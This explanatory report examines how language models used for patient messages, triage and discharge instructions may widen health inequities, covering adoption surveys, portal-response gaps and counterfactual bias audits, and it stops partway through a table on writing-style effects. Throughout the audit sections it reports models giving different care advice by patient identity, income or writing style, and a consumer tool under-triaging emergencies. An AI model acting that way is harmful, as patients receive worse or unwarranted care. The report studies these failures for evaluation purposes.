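# Language models in clinical communication: health inequities and the proposed safeguards

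## Where are language models used in clinical communication, and when does a tool widen a health gap?

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. The best-known products are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Hospitals and clinics now use these models for clinical communication, which is the written or spoken exchange between patients and those who care for them, such as a message about a new rash or take-home instructions after surgery. Many patients also ask a chatbot their health questions instead of going to a clinic.

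Much of the demand for language models inside hospitals comes from patient portal messages, which patients send to their care team through a clinic or hospital's secure website or app. Researchers at NYU Langone analyzed more than 8 billion interactions between patients and providers and found that portal messages rose by 153 percent between 2020 and 2025. Phone calls fell by only 6 percent in that period, and patients still visit the office two to three times a year on average, so answering the messages mostly added to the work care teams already had.

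### Uses and adoption

The best national figures for the United States come from Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. They analyzed 2,203 hospitals' answers to a survey that the American Hospital Association ran between April and October 2025. Of these hospitals, 77 percent reported some use of generative AI, which produces new text. The survey had questions about four of the six uses that matter for communication with patients.

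| Use | What the model does | US hospitals using it, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | Turns a recording of a consultation into a clinical note | 73% |
| AI drafts | Writes a reply to a portal message for a clinician to edit, send or discard | 42% (all AI-written portal messages) |
| Discharge instructions | Writes the summary a patient takes home | 34% |
| Patient chatbots | Answers patients' questions directly | 32% |
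| Translation | Puts messages or instructions into the patient's language | No item in the survey |
| Message triage | Sorts messages by how urgently they need attention and from whom | No item in the survey |

These are counts of hospitals, and a hospital that has a drafting tool may send very few of its drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 366 studies, 35 of them on AI drafts. In the live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafting function and had to edit nearly every draft before sending it. For triage, the review lists several experiments with language models and one live trial of a simpler text classifier, which routed messages automatically and cut response times.

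Adoption is growing fast. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5 percent of hospitals in 2024 used generative AI built into the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts. The matching figure for 2025 is 61 percent, so the share roughly doubled. Comparing the 2024 figure with the 77 percent figure would overstate the growth, because the 77 percent is not limited to AI built into the record. A smaller poll found similar levels for 2026. The market-research firm Eliciting Insights asked executives at 120 health systems and found 36 percent using AI to draft replies to patients and 68 percent using it for note-taking, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026).

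Patients also use chatbots on their own. In a May 2026 poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy organization, 29 percent of adults said they use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17 percent in June 2024. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that people use chatbots to help diagnose themselves and to understand lab results, among other things, and that nearly all of these users find the answers helpful. These are the users' own judgments, and people can find an answer helpful even when it is wrong.

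### Disparity, inequity and bias

A health disparity is a measured difference in care or health between groups. A health inequity is a disparity that people judge unfair and avoidable. If patients over 80 send fewer portal messages than patients of 50, for example, that is a disparity. Few people would call it an inequity if the older patients prefer to phone and someone answers, but most would if those patients gave up because the app kept logging them out.

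A person, procedure or model is biased if it consistently treats groups differently when the relevant facts are the same. Bias can cause a disparity, but each can also occur without the other. An understaffed clinic may answer every message late without any bias among its staff. If most of its patients have Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, Medicaid patients as a group will wait longer. A model may also write curt drafts for one group, but if a clinician fixes every draft before sending it, the bias doesn't affect patients.

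### The gaps that exist without AI

Portal messaging was unequal before language models were involved. *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language* (Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1.27 million message threads that 341,836 patients of Mass General Brigham, a large health system in eastern Massachusetts, sent to their primary care doctors in 2021. The researchers measured how often anyone on the care team replied within one business day. They adjusted for age, illness and other traits, and in effect compared patients who wrote to the same clinic, from the same zip code, at similar times.

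| Who was less likely to get a reply within one business day | Raw gap, in percentage points | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients, compared with White | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Hispanic patients, compared with White | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Medicaid, compared with commercial insurance | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Medicare and Medicaid together, compared with commercial insurance | 9.1 | 4.9 |
| Spanish preferred, compared with English | 10.4 | 4.1 |

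The evidence on waiting times is weaker. Half of the threads from patients who preferred English had a first reply within 4.0 hours, compared with 8.4 hours for those who preferred Spanish. When the researchers compared patients of the same clinic, most differences in waiting time were too small to distinguish from chance, and Hispanic patients heard back about an hour sooner than White patients.

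Rotenstein and colleagues take this shrinkage as a sign that clinics with more minority, Medicaid and Spanish-speaking patients have fewer staff for messages, or slower routines. Much of the disparity would then come from where people get their care. It could still be an inequity, since the statistical adjustment doesn't change how long patients actually wait. It is unclear how much the delay harms patients, because nobody has firmly linked reply speed to health outcomes.

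Patients may also get a reply from someone other than the person they wrote to. Tang, Mishuris and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in Care Team Response to Patient Portal Messages by Patient Race*, examined 57,704 threads from Boston Medical Center, a safety-net hospital where half the patients live at or below the poverty line. After adjustment, the chance of getting any reply differed little by race. But Black patients were 3.95 percentage points less likely than White patients to hear from an attending physician (a relative drop of 17.4 percent) and 3.01 points more likely to hear from a registered nurse. Income and insurance vary less with race at this hospital than at most, which makes it harder to attribute the gap to class. The researchers did not have the text of the messages, so they could not rule out that the groups were asking for different things.

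Tang's next study, published in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2026, included the text of patients' messages. It covered 3.6 million threads from 511,020 adults between 2021 and 2023, according to Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Study Finds How Patients Write Their Messages May Affect Whether Their Doctor*. The response rate from the intended clinician was 3.7 percentage points lower for Black patients than for White patients, and writing style accounted for 48 percent of that difference.

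In many practices, a portal message goes first to a shared pool, where a nurse or medical assistant decides within seconds, and with little clinical context, whether to answer it or pass it on, according to epocrates' *Portal triage tracks prose style, not clinical need* (2026). Medical Economics' *How patients write portal messages may decide whether their physician ever sees* (2026) reports that 77.5 percent of threads got a reply from somebody, but only 32.0 percent got one from the clinician the patient had addressed. Messages that opened with the clinician's last name reached that clinician 38.7 percent of the time, compared with 25.7 percent for messages with no greeting. Messages of 200 words or more reached the clinician 49.7 percent of the time, compared with 21.0 percent for those of 25 words or fewer.

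To investigate the group differences, the researchers used software to code about 990,000 English-language threads by topic and style. The software sorted messages into 20 topics and recorded their length, reading level, sentiment, punctuation, politeness and opening line as features of style. The researchers then calculated how much of each gap was associated with topic and how much with style.

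| Gap in replies from the intended clinician | Share that writing style accounts for |
|---|---|
| Black and White patients | 48.0% |
| Hispanic and White patients | 34.9% |
| High school and college education | 60.5% |
| Medicaid and commercial insurance | 42.8% |

Topic accounted for only 5.7 percent of the gap between Black and White patients, so close to half of the gap remains unexplained by either coding.

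The epocrates headline goes too far, though. Triage did track need to a fair extent. Physicians answered 19.6 percent of refill requests and 50.2 percent of questions about blood pressure, which is roughly how a shared inbox ought to work. Differences in topic do little to explain why some groups reach their doctor less often, but this finding depends on 20 broad topics being a good enough measure of need. A blood pressure message from a patient who has been fainting falls under the same topic as one from a patient asking which cuff to buy, and the first is probably longer. Some of what the analysis attributes to style could therefore be clinical detail. The researchers reply that the pattern held across topics and patient groups, which helps their case, but an observational study of this kind cannot show that style caused the difference.

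All three studies come from Boston, and the two at Mass General Brigham share authors and a year of data. The three studies are good evidence that the gaps exist in the two health systems studied, but their size elsewhere is mostly a guess.

### What it means to "amplify" a gap

None of these studies tested a language model. People who worry about AI in medicine often say it will amplify inequity, and they use "amplify" to mean reproducing a gap, enlarging it, or spreading one error across many sites.

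A tool reproduces a gap when it carries an existing disparity forward at about the same size. Suppose a hospital trains a triage model on its own past decisions, and staff tended not to forward short messages without a greeting to the doctor. The model does the same, and a gap of 3.7 points stays at 3.7 points. Tang and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI tends to perpetuate inequalities in its training data. According to Medical Economics, the 2026 study also raises the opposite possibility, that AI could summarize the clinical content of a message and remove the style before anyone sorts it.

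A tool widens a gap when the difference between groups is larger with the tool than without it. Showing this requires a comparison with what came before the tool, or with what staff would otherwise have done. Evidence that a model treats two groups differently in a test is not enough, because the hurried nurse it assists may treat them even more differently.

A gap can also widen when every group improves. In a hypothetical example, a hospital has a language model rewrite its discharge instructions, then checks what share of patients can name the symptoms that should bring them back. Group A starts at 60 percent and group B at 40 percent. The absolute gap is A's rate minus B's, and the relative gap is that difference divided by A's rate.

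| Hypothetical example | Before | After, outcome 1 | After, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Group B | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| Absolute gap | 20 points | 30 points | 25 points |
| Relative gap | 33% | 37.5% | 31% |

In outcome 1, both groups do better and the gap widens on both measures. In outcome 2, the absolute gap widens while the relative gap narrows slightly, so one could accurately say that the tool widened the gap or that it narrowed it. The relative gap widens, however, if one counts the patients who *cannot* name the warning signs. Group B's failure rate was 1.5 times group A's before the change (60 percent against 40) and is 2.25 times as high in outcome 2 (45 against 20). A claim that a tool narrowed or widened a gap means little without knowing which measure it uses.

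The hospital also can't decide what to do from a wider gap alone. If it withdrew the new instructions in outcome 1, the gap would shrink back to 20 points, but group B would be worse off, at 40 percent instead of 50. The better response is to find out why the instructions work less well for group B and fix the cause.

A triage nurse's blind spot affects the patients of one clinic, and the nurse at the next clinic may have a different one. A flaw in a widely used model appears at every site that runs it, so a patient who changes hospitals may encounter it again. This is a concern because the market for AI drafts is concentrated. Richwine and colleagues found that 77 percent of hospitals that generate portal messages with AI rely solely on their records vendor's tool, and a single vendor, Epic, supplies the records software of 53 percent of US hospitals. Epic says that more than 85 percent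 of its customers now use its AI, though that count includes products unrelated to messages. Sites with the same vendor don't necessarily run the same tool, since many of the pilots that Guo and colleagues reviewed added their own customization. When a vendor corrects a shared flaw, the correction can also reach every site.

A language model might leave some patients worse off than others in four ways. It may answer differently when a patient's stated identity, such as race or sex, changes. It may respond to how a patient writes or speaks, as the triage staff in Boston seem to have done. It may work less well in the patient's language. Or some patients may lack access to it.

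## Does the answer change when only the patient's stated identity changes?

A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of text. It picks up which words tend to occur together, whether or not the association is fair or true. If clinical notes, textbooks and web forums often link a group with a disease or a stereotype, the model will tend to do the same. Some of that text also contains errors, such as the old myth that Black people have thicker skin than White people. Clinicians absorb such errors too. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an experiment in which half of the White trainee doctors believed false claims about how Black and White bodies differ. The trainees who believed these claims rated a Black patient's pain lower.

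Early models learned some of this. In 2023 Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions about race-based medical myths, five times each. Every model made some debunked claims, and the answers varied between runs, as Young and Matthews recount. In 2024 Zack and colleagues had GPT-4 write patient cases for 18 conditions, then compared the patients' demographics with US statistics. GPT-4 exaggerated the demographic patterns, for example by making too many of its patients with sarcoidosis, lupus or high blood pressure Black.

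Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* with two reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Together, the models wrote 36,000 cases. The researchers counted a condition as misrepresented if a group's share of the cases differed from its real share by more than 20 percentage points.

| Model | Typical (median) excess of Black patients | Conditions misrepresented by race | Conditions misrepresented by gender |
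|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Zack's figures) | 15 points | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| o3-mini | 44 points | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 points | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The skew in these results may arise because each request was for a single patient. A sensible writer asked to invent one sarcoidosis patient may well choose a typical one, and a model that does this a thousand times produces a badly skewed population. Docking and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They also read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 cases and found that it justified its choices with phrases like "more prevalent in" but never cited an actual rate. The associations are therefore in the models, and they could do harm in teaching materials. Testing whether they lead a model to treat real patients differently would require a different experiment.

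### The counterfactual test

Real patients differ in many ways, so a gap between the answers two of them get proves little about the model. In a counterfactual test, researchers remove the other differences by giving a model the same case several times, changing only one patient detail, and comparing the answers. Economists tested employers this way long before, by sending out identical résumés under White-sounding and Black-sounding names. The résumés with White-sounding names got more callbacks.

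Young and Matthews' audit of pain treatment, which they ran in November 2026, shows the steps.

1. Write a case. One of theirs is a 38-year-old who has had sudden pain in the left side for three hours, has vomited twice and can't sit still. There is blood in the urine, which points to a kidney stone.
2. Fix the question. The prompt tells the model to act as an emergency physician and return a pain score from 0 to 10, one of four classes of painkiller (from none up to a strong opioid) and a one-sentence reason.
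3. Change only the identity. The patient is White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and a man or a woman, which makes eight versions. In another round the prompt leaves out race and sex and gives a name instead, such as Greg Baker or Lakisha Washington.
4. Run every version several times, since models choose their words partly at random. Where the software allowed it, the researchers reused the same seeds (numbers that fix the random choices) for every version.
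5. Compare each version with a reference patient, here the White man, on the same case and seed. The share of answers that change is the flip rate. The average difference in pain score or opioid use shows which group the changes favor.
6. Run the identical prompt again with new seeds, and count how often the answer changes anyway. This share is the noise floor.

Many audits skip the last step, which is a serious problem.

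### Flip rates and the noise floor

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often a model makes different decisions when given the same case again. They built a clinical agent, a model that works through a case in steps, from triage to ordering tests to prescribing. They ran it ten times on each of 16 invented cases, changing nothing between runs. Its decisions differed in 8.7 percent of the comparisons between runs. In an earlier pilot, the agent twice assessed the same patient, who had blood-test and ECG signs of heart damage, and recommended intensive care only once.

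The noise varied by decision. It was 2.2 percent for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for whether to be cautious about controlled drugs, for which the researchers had given the agent no criteria. Across six models, the overall noise floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. Setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next word, removed the noise in three of the four models the team ran on its own computer, but didn't fully remove it in a model hosted by a commercial provider.

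A flip rate of 9 percent may therefore not be evidence of bias, but it doesn't show that the model is fair either.

Suppose an audit asks a model whether to offer an opioid in 1,000 cases, each with a White and a Black version, and the noise floor is 8.7 percent. If race makes no difference, about 87 pairs will still get different answers. Suppose instead that the model is biased, and offers the opioid to White patients with probability *p* = 97.9 percent and to Black patients with probability *q* = 92.9 percent. If these probabilities are the same in every case, two runs on the same White patient disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 4.1 percent, and two runs on the same Black patient disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), or 13.2 percent. The noise floor, averaged over the two groups, is still 8.7 percent.

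The White and Black versions get different answers with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). This rearranges into the formula that Bellibatlu and colleagues give:

expected flip rate = average noise floor + (*p* − *q*)²

The bias affects the flip rate only through its square. A bias of five percentage points (0.05) therefore adds 0.0025, or a quarter of a percentage point, which brings the flip rate to about 8.9 percent.

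| Expected result in 1,000 pairs | No bias | Five-point bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with different answers | 87 | about 89 |
| Only the White patient gets the opioid | about 44 | about 70 |
| Only the Black patient gets the opioid | about 44 | about 20 |

An auditor who only counts flips would miss the bias, because the count is 89 instead of 87 and chance alone typically moves it by about nine in either direction. Checking the direction of the flips reveals a split of 70 against 20, which chance would almost never produce. So a flip rate near the floor is weak evidence for or against bias, and the useful figure is the balance between the two kinds of flip. That balance can also mislead if the model favors one group in some cases and the other group in others, and the two effects cancel out.

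Rerunning the same prompt may also be too weak a comparison, because changing the patient's identity changes the wording, and wording affects models' answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time. When they kept the gender the same and paraphrased one sentence, the model changed its answer 14.1 percent of the time. Most of the apparent sensitivity to gender was probably sensitivity to any edit.

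As before, though, two similar flip rates don't rule out a modest bias in one direction. Yang and colleagues mostly rely on finer measures based on the model's probabilities for each answer, which can detect shifts too small to flip an answer. Their method did find a clear gender bias where there was good reason to expect one, when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

### Studies that found differences

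In one of the largest counterfactual tests in medicine, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models were more likely to recommend a CT scan or MRI for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. Some models also recommended mental health evaluations based on who the patient was.

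*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller version of the study, shows the size of the effects more clearly. It used 500 cases and 23 identity groups, plus a control version of each case with no identity stated. The models had to decide how urgent each case was, what tests to run, where to treat the patient and whether to arrange a mental health assessment.

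The size of the effect depended heavily on what the models were asked. All nine models varied their mental health recommendations by group. GPT-4o was 73.3 percent more likely to recommend an assessment for unhoused patients than for the control, and 40.6 percent more likely to do so for transgender men. Only two models showed a significant difference in urgency for any group, and the shifts were about 3 percent, toward higher urgency for Black, Native American and unhoused patients.

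The models were more likely to recommend urgent care and invasive procedures for Black, unhoused and LGBTQIA+ patients than for control patients. They were less likely to recommend scans for low-income patients. Bias can harm patients through unnecessary procedures as well as through withheld care. A transgender patient who comes in with chest pain and gets a psychiatric referral may reasonably feel that nobody took the chest pain seriously.

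The group later repeated the test on GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 flagship model, using 500 cases and 32 labels. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100 percent of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels, compared with 41 to 73 percent for comparable groups with GPT-4o. The noise floor can't explain this result, because random variation doesn't produce the same recommendation in every case.

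It could explain some others. Young and Matthews list several audits that report flip rates or similar figures:

- In their own earlier test of emergency triage, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9 and 43.8 percent of answers, depending on the model.
- Adding a demographic prefix to medical exam questions changed 20.3 percent of answers across six models.
- A set of 4,806 matched question pairs showed accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 percentage points between groups in twelve models.

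A flip rate of 43.8 percent is well above any floor that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured. A rate of 9.9 percent is hardly above the floor of their main model, and because floors differ so much between models, it can't be interpreted without measuring the floor of the model that produced it. The accuracy gaps are harder to explain as noise, because random noise should lower every group's accuracy about equally.

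Two more triage studies report bias. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, looked at combinations of sex and race, since a model could treat Black women differently even if it showed no overall difference by sex or by race. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) reports discriminatory behavior in tests of 32 indirect details about the patient, each in a favorable and an unfavorable version.

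### Text written for patients and nurses

Most of these studies have models make clinical decisions, but hospitals mainly use models to write, as the adoption figures in the previous section show. There is much less evidence on whether the writing changes with the patient's identity.

Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, come closest to testing everyday use. They had four models write discharge instructions from the records of 100 hospital encounters by patients with HIV. Each model wrote four versions per encounter, one each for an African American, Asian, Hispanic White and non-Hispanic White patient. The researchers then used software to score the text's tone, subjectivity and reading level, and counted the names and other specific terms in it.

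Tone, subjectivity, reading level and the most common words did not differ significantly by race in any of the four models. The only significant result was for the count of specific terms in GPT-4's text, which fell just below the usual threshold (p = 0.047). It was no longer significant when the researchers compared the groups two at a time and corrected for the number of comparisons.

This is somewhat reassuring about tone, but the software couldn't assess whether the instructions were correct. A version that left out a follow-up appointment could score as warm and readable as one that included it. The researchers also compared averages across racial groups instead of comparing the four versions of each patient's instructions with each other, which loses much of the advantage of a counterfactual design. They warn that 100 encounters may be too few to detect subtle differences. The models,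 which include GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0, are old.

In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined the content of 9,600 nursing care plans that GPT-4 wrote for one scenario, in which a heart patient insults a nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip. They varied the patient's sex, age, income, education and place of residence, but not race, and generated 100 plans for each of the 96 combinations. Two researchers then coded which of eight themes each plan covered.

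Some themes did depend on the patient. Plans for the oldest patients were 62 percent more likely to include family support than plans for the youngest, and 33 percent more likely to cover pain and medication. Plans for low-income patients were 10 percent less likely to suggest changes to the patient's surroundings. Senior nurses rated the quality of a sample of 500 plans on a five-point scale, and the average score was 4.47. Plans for city patients scored 0.22 points higher on completeness and 0.09 points lower on safety.

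With 100 runs per combination, noise is unlikely to explain the differences. But they all come from one fairly odd scenario. It's also hard to say who is worse off. Family support seems reasonable to offer an 80-year-old in hospital, and I doubt many patients would notice a difference of 0.09 in a nurse's safety rating.

### Null and mixed results

Young and Matthews' pain audit is the most thorough test with a null result. They started with four small models on six cases of their own, then widened the test to 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested some models at more than one reasoning setting, which made 24 configurations in total. Most configurations also answered 50 cases from Q-Pain, an older set that a clinician wrote to test for bias in pain treatment.

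The wider test included 1,386 comparisons between a patient and the White male reference. With that many comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold, researchers should expect false alarms, possibly dozens, so they use a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests. Twenty-five comparisons looked significant before this correction, and none did afterward. When the researchers corrected within each configuration separately, six differences remained significant. All six favored Black patients, who got slightly higher pain scores or more offers of an opioid.

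This is strong evidence that any bias in pain scores is tiny. On the Q-Pain cases, the researchers could show that 237 of the 238 differences were smaller than a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. The results on who was offered an opioid are less precise. In the first round, which had only six cases, the researchers could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. In the second, they could rule out a gap of more than 10 points in 229 of the 238 comparisons, but a gap of 5 points in only 170.

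Q-Pain is also limited as a test of bias. The expert would offer the opioid in all 50 cases, and 9 of the 17 configurations tested offered it to the reference patient at least 95 percent of the time. If a model offers the drug to nearly everyone, the test can show little difference between patients. Bias would be more likely to appear in cases where a reasonable doctor could either offer or withhold the drug.

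ChatGPT Health, the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, also showed no detectable effect of race or gender. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) covers 60 cases in 16 versions each. According to TechBriefly (2026), the results were too imprecise to rule out clinically important differences. The tool told patients to seek less urgent care than they needed in 52 percent of true emergencies.

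The most informative mixed result comes from *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), by Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas. Most counterfactual tests can detect a changed answer but can't establish which answer was right. The researchers addressed this by using real emergency records from two hospitals to pair patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. They asked three open models which patient should go first, and the models picked the right one well above chance. The researchers then added a detail to the record and asked again.

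*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that calling the sicker patient a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the model's choice away from them in up to 9.4 percent of comparisons, and mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5 percent. Young and Matthews also list homelessness, age and substance use as harmful details. In a study with 221,556 comparisons, race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

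### Why the studies disagree

Model generation can't fully explain why results differ between studies. The pain treatment results are consistent with newer models being better. GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated groups differently on Q-Pain, a later study of GPT-4 and Gemini found no effect of race or sex in 40 real hospital cases, and the 2026 audit found almost no effect. But GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o on Omar's test, and the reasoning models stereotyped more than GPT-4 did.

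The studies' findings on race differ less than their headlines suggest. Omar and colleagues found the largest effects for homelessness, sexuality and gender identity, none of which the pain audit tested. When they pooled all nine models, Black patients' urgency scores rose by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Dallas team likewise found that social and psychiatric details mattered but race didn't.

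The task probably matters too. A pain case gives the model vital signs, behavior and a diagnosis. In a pilot, Young and Matthews also included the patient's own pain rating, and two of their four models copied it every time, so their answers could not show bias. An emergency case about a broken wrist contains almost no information about whether the patient needs a mental health assessment, so the identity label may be the only detail in the prompt that looks relevant. That would explain why the mental health question produced the biggest gaps. This is a guess, but it fits Bellibatlu's finding that the agent was least consistent on the question with no criteria.

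How the prompt conveys identity could also matter. Developers train models to be careful about race, so the words "Black woman" might trigger a caution that the name Lakisha Washington would not. Young and Matthews expected names to reveal a bias that labels hid, but the names did not. Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than White men's, but most of the gap came from one of the two White male names. The other patients' ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's and 0.010 higher than Todd Walsh's. If the study had used only one name per group, this difference between names could have been mistaken for a racial difference.

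The format of the requested answer can affect results as much as the patient's stated identity. Young and Matthews cite an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction. Asking for a ranking instead of a rating changed results by as much as the demographic effects. The pain audit asked for a score in a rigid format, while the Dallas study forced a choice between two patients, where a small effect can decide the outcome. Neither format resembles a conversational reply to a patient's message, and a null result in one format doesn't carry over to the other.

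The remaining disagreement is statistical. When Yang and colleagues reran Q-Pain with harmless edits for comparison, those edits produced effects matching four of the five significant demographic effects. This objection is weaker against Omar's studies, which average over hundreds of cases per group, so most random noise cancels out. But the control patient in those studies has no label, so a gap between a labeled patient and the control could partly reflect the presence of any extra words. Comparing one label with another avoids this problem, as does adding a sham label with no social meaning, which Bellibatlu's team included in their design.

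### When is a difference medically justified?

A model that ignored identity completely would give bad medical advice. Abdominal pain may call for a pregnancy test in a 25-year-old woman but not in a man of the same age. Chest pain is more worrying at 70 than at 20. A patient who sleeps outside may need a longer hospital stay after surgery because they have nowhere to keep the wound clean. A counterfactual test counts all of these medically justified differences as flips.

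Whether a different answer is justified depends partly on what the identity detail adds to the rest of the case. If the record already shows that a patient has sickle cell disease, the patient's race adds nothing about how much pain they are in. Income can be a good reason to prescribe a cheaper drug that works equally well, but it has no bearing on whether a head injury needs a scan. Mental health screening is a harder case because LGBTQIA+ people have higher rates of depression on average. That might justify a somewhat higher screening rate, but not recommending screening in every case regardless of why the patient came in.

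People can easily invent justifications for results they have already seen, so Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote down in advance which direction of difference would be clinically defensible for each combination of identity and task. Others could dispute the list, but nobody could change it afterward to excuse a model's results.

The Dallas team knew which patient got worse, but that doesn't quite settle whether the model was wrong to change its answer. The researchers added the detail to the record of the patient who later deteriorated. If frequent visitors really do deteriorate less often than other patients with the same vital signs, a well-calibrated model should lower their priority a little, and this test would count every resulting flip as harmful. The team also compared stigmatizing and neutral wording, and the stigmatizing version did more damage every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage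 points. This comparison would be more convincing if the wordings always described the same facts, but one pair set "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" against "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which describe different patients. Still, it is hard to see why injecting heroin today should make someone less urgent.

### How models compare with clinicians

Whether a model's bias widens a gap depends on what clinicians would have done, but few studies compare the two directly on the same cases. The best known uses MedPerturb, a set of clinical cases in which researchers altered the patient's gender or the style of the text. They had models and human experts decide on treatment, and concluded that the changes influenced the models more. When Yang and colleagues reanalyzed the model results using harmless edits as the comparison, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. This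 removes most of the evidence that models are more easily swayed than clinicians, though it doesn't show that they are less easily swayed.

The models look better in the indirect comparison. Among real emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45 percent of women and 56 percent of men got an opioid, according to Young and Matthews. Their audit would have detected a gap that large in most of the models if it existed. But the doctors were treating people in a busy department, while the models were reading tidy paragraphs. Doctors' behavior in written cases is inconsistent too. An early study found that race and sex changed which patients doctors would send for a heart procedure, but other researchers later contested it. In a study of simulated patients with back pain, only female clinicians gave women higher ratings than men for antidepressants and mental health referral.

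Clinicians often use stigmatizing language in their notes, usually without meaning to, and it affects the decisions of colleagues who read them. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intolerance* that it also skews the decisions of leading language models. A model that ignores the patient's race can still pass on a clinician's bias if the clinician wrote it into the chart.

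## Are patients served worse because of how they write or speak?

Few patients state their race, income or schooling in a message to a clinic, but their writing often hints at these things, because spelling, tone, dialect and the way people tell a story vary between groups. Staff in Boston seem to have responded to such differences when they sorted portal messages. A language model may do so too, because everything in a message affects which words it predicts next. A tidy message resembles the cases in medical textbooks, while one full of typos resembles web forum posts, which probably got less careful answers in the training data.

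In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) removed the signs of gender from patients' messages and had language models predict gender from the remaining text. The models' advice differed between patients they classified as men and those they classified as women. In a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, cited in *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026), dialect alone brought out covert prejudice in general-purpose models.

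There is also reason to expect models to cope well. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) points out that their training data include forums and health articles in everyday language, so they have learned to match lay descriptions with medical terms. Clinicians have seen ChatGPT connect "pins and needles" in the arms with the medical term paraesthesia.

### Small changes to patients' messages

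Gourabathina's team tested whether changes with no medical meaning alter a model's advice. They used four models: GPT-4, a large and a small version of Meta's Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, which its developer built for medicine. The cases were 61 invented cancer patients, each with a message to the oncologist, and 147 health questions from Reddit. The researchers made nine altered versions of each case:

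- They swapped the patient's gender, or removed it.
- They made the tone uncertain, or "colorful," with words like "wow" and "really."
- They added typos, added white space, turned periods into exclamation marks, or put the whole text in lowercase or in capitals.

The typos and white space represented patients with little technical skill or limited English proficiency, the term in US law and research for people who speak English less than very well. The uncertain tone represented patients with health anxiety. One message comes from a 51-year-old woman who had started immunotherapy for melanoma a month earlier.

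| Original message (excerpts) | Uncertain version |
|---|---|
| "I've developed a rash on my arms and legs" | "I think I've developed a rash on my arms and legs" |
| "Is this a side effect of my treatment" | "Is this perhaps a side effect of my treatment" |
| "or should I be concerned about something else?" | "or should I maybe be concerned about something else? I'm not sure." |

Immunotherapy can cause serious skin reactions, so she should probably call her cancer team however she phrases the question.

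Each model answered every version three times. The small Llama model then read the answers and recorded whether each one told the patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test or other clinical resource. The researchers calculated three rates from these records:

- The treatment shift rate is the flip rate between the original message and the altered one.
- The reduced care rate counts only changes toward less care, such as telling a patient to manage at home after first advising against it.
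- The reduced care error rate counts only the reductions that were wrong, judging by clinicians' answers to the same messages.

The researchers subtracted the rates they found when they reran the original message, so the results are increases above the noise floor.

| Advice on managing at home | Any shift, in percentage points | Toward less care | Wrongly toward less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
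| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Average of all nine changes | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
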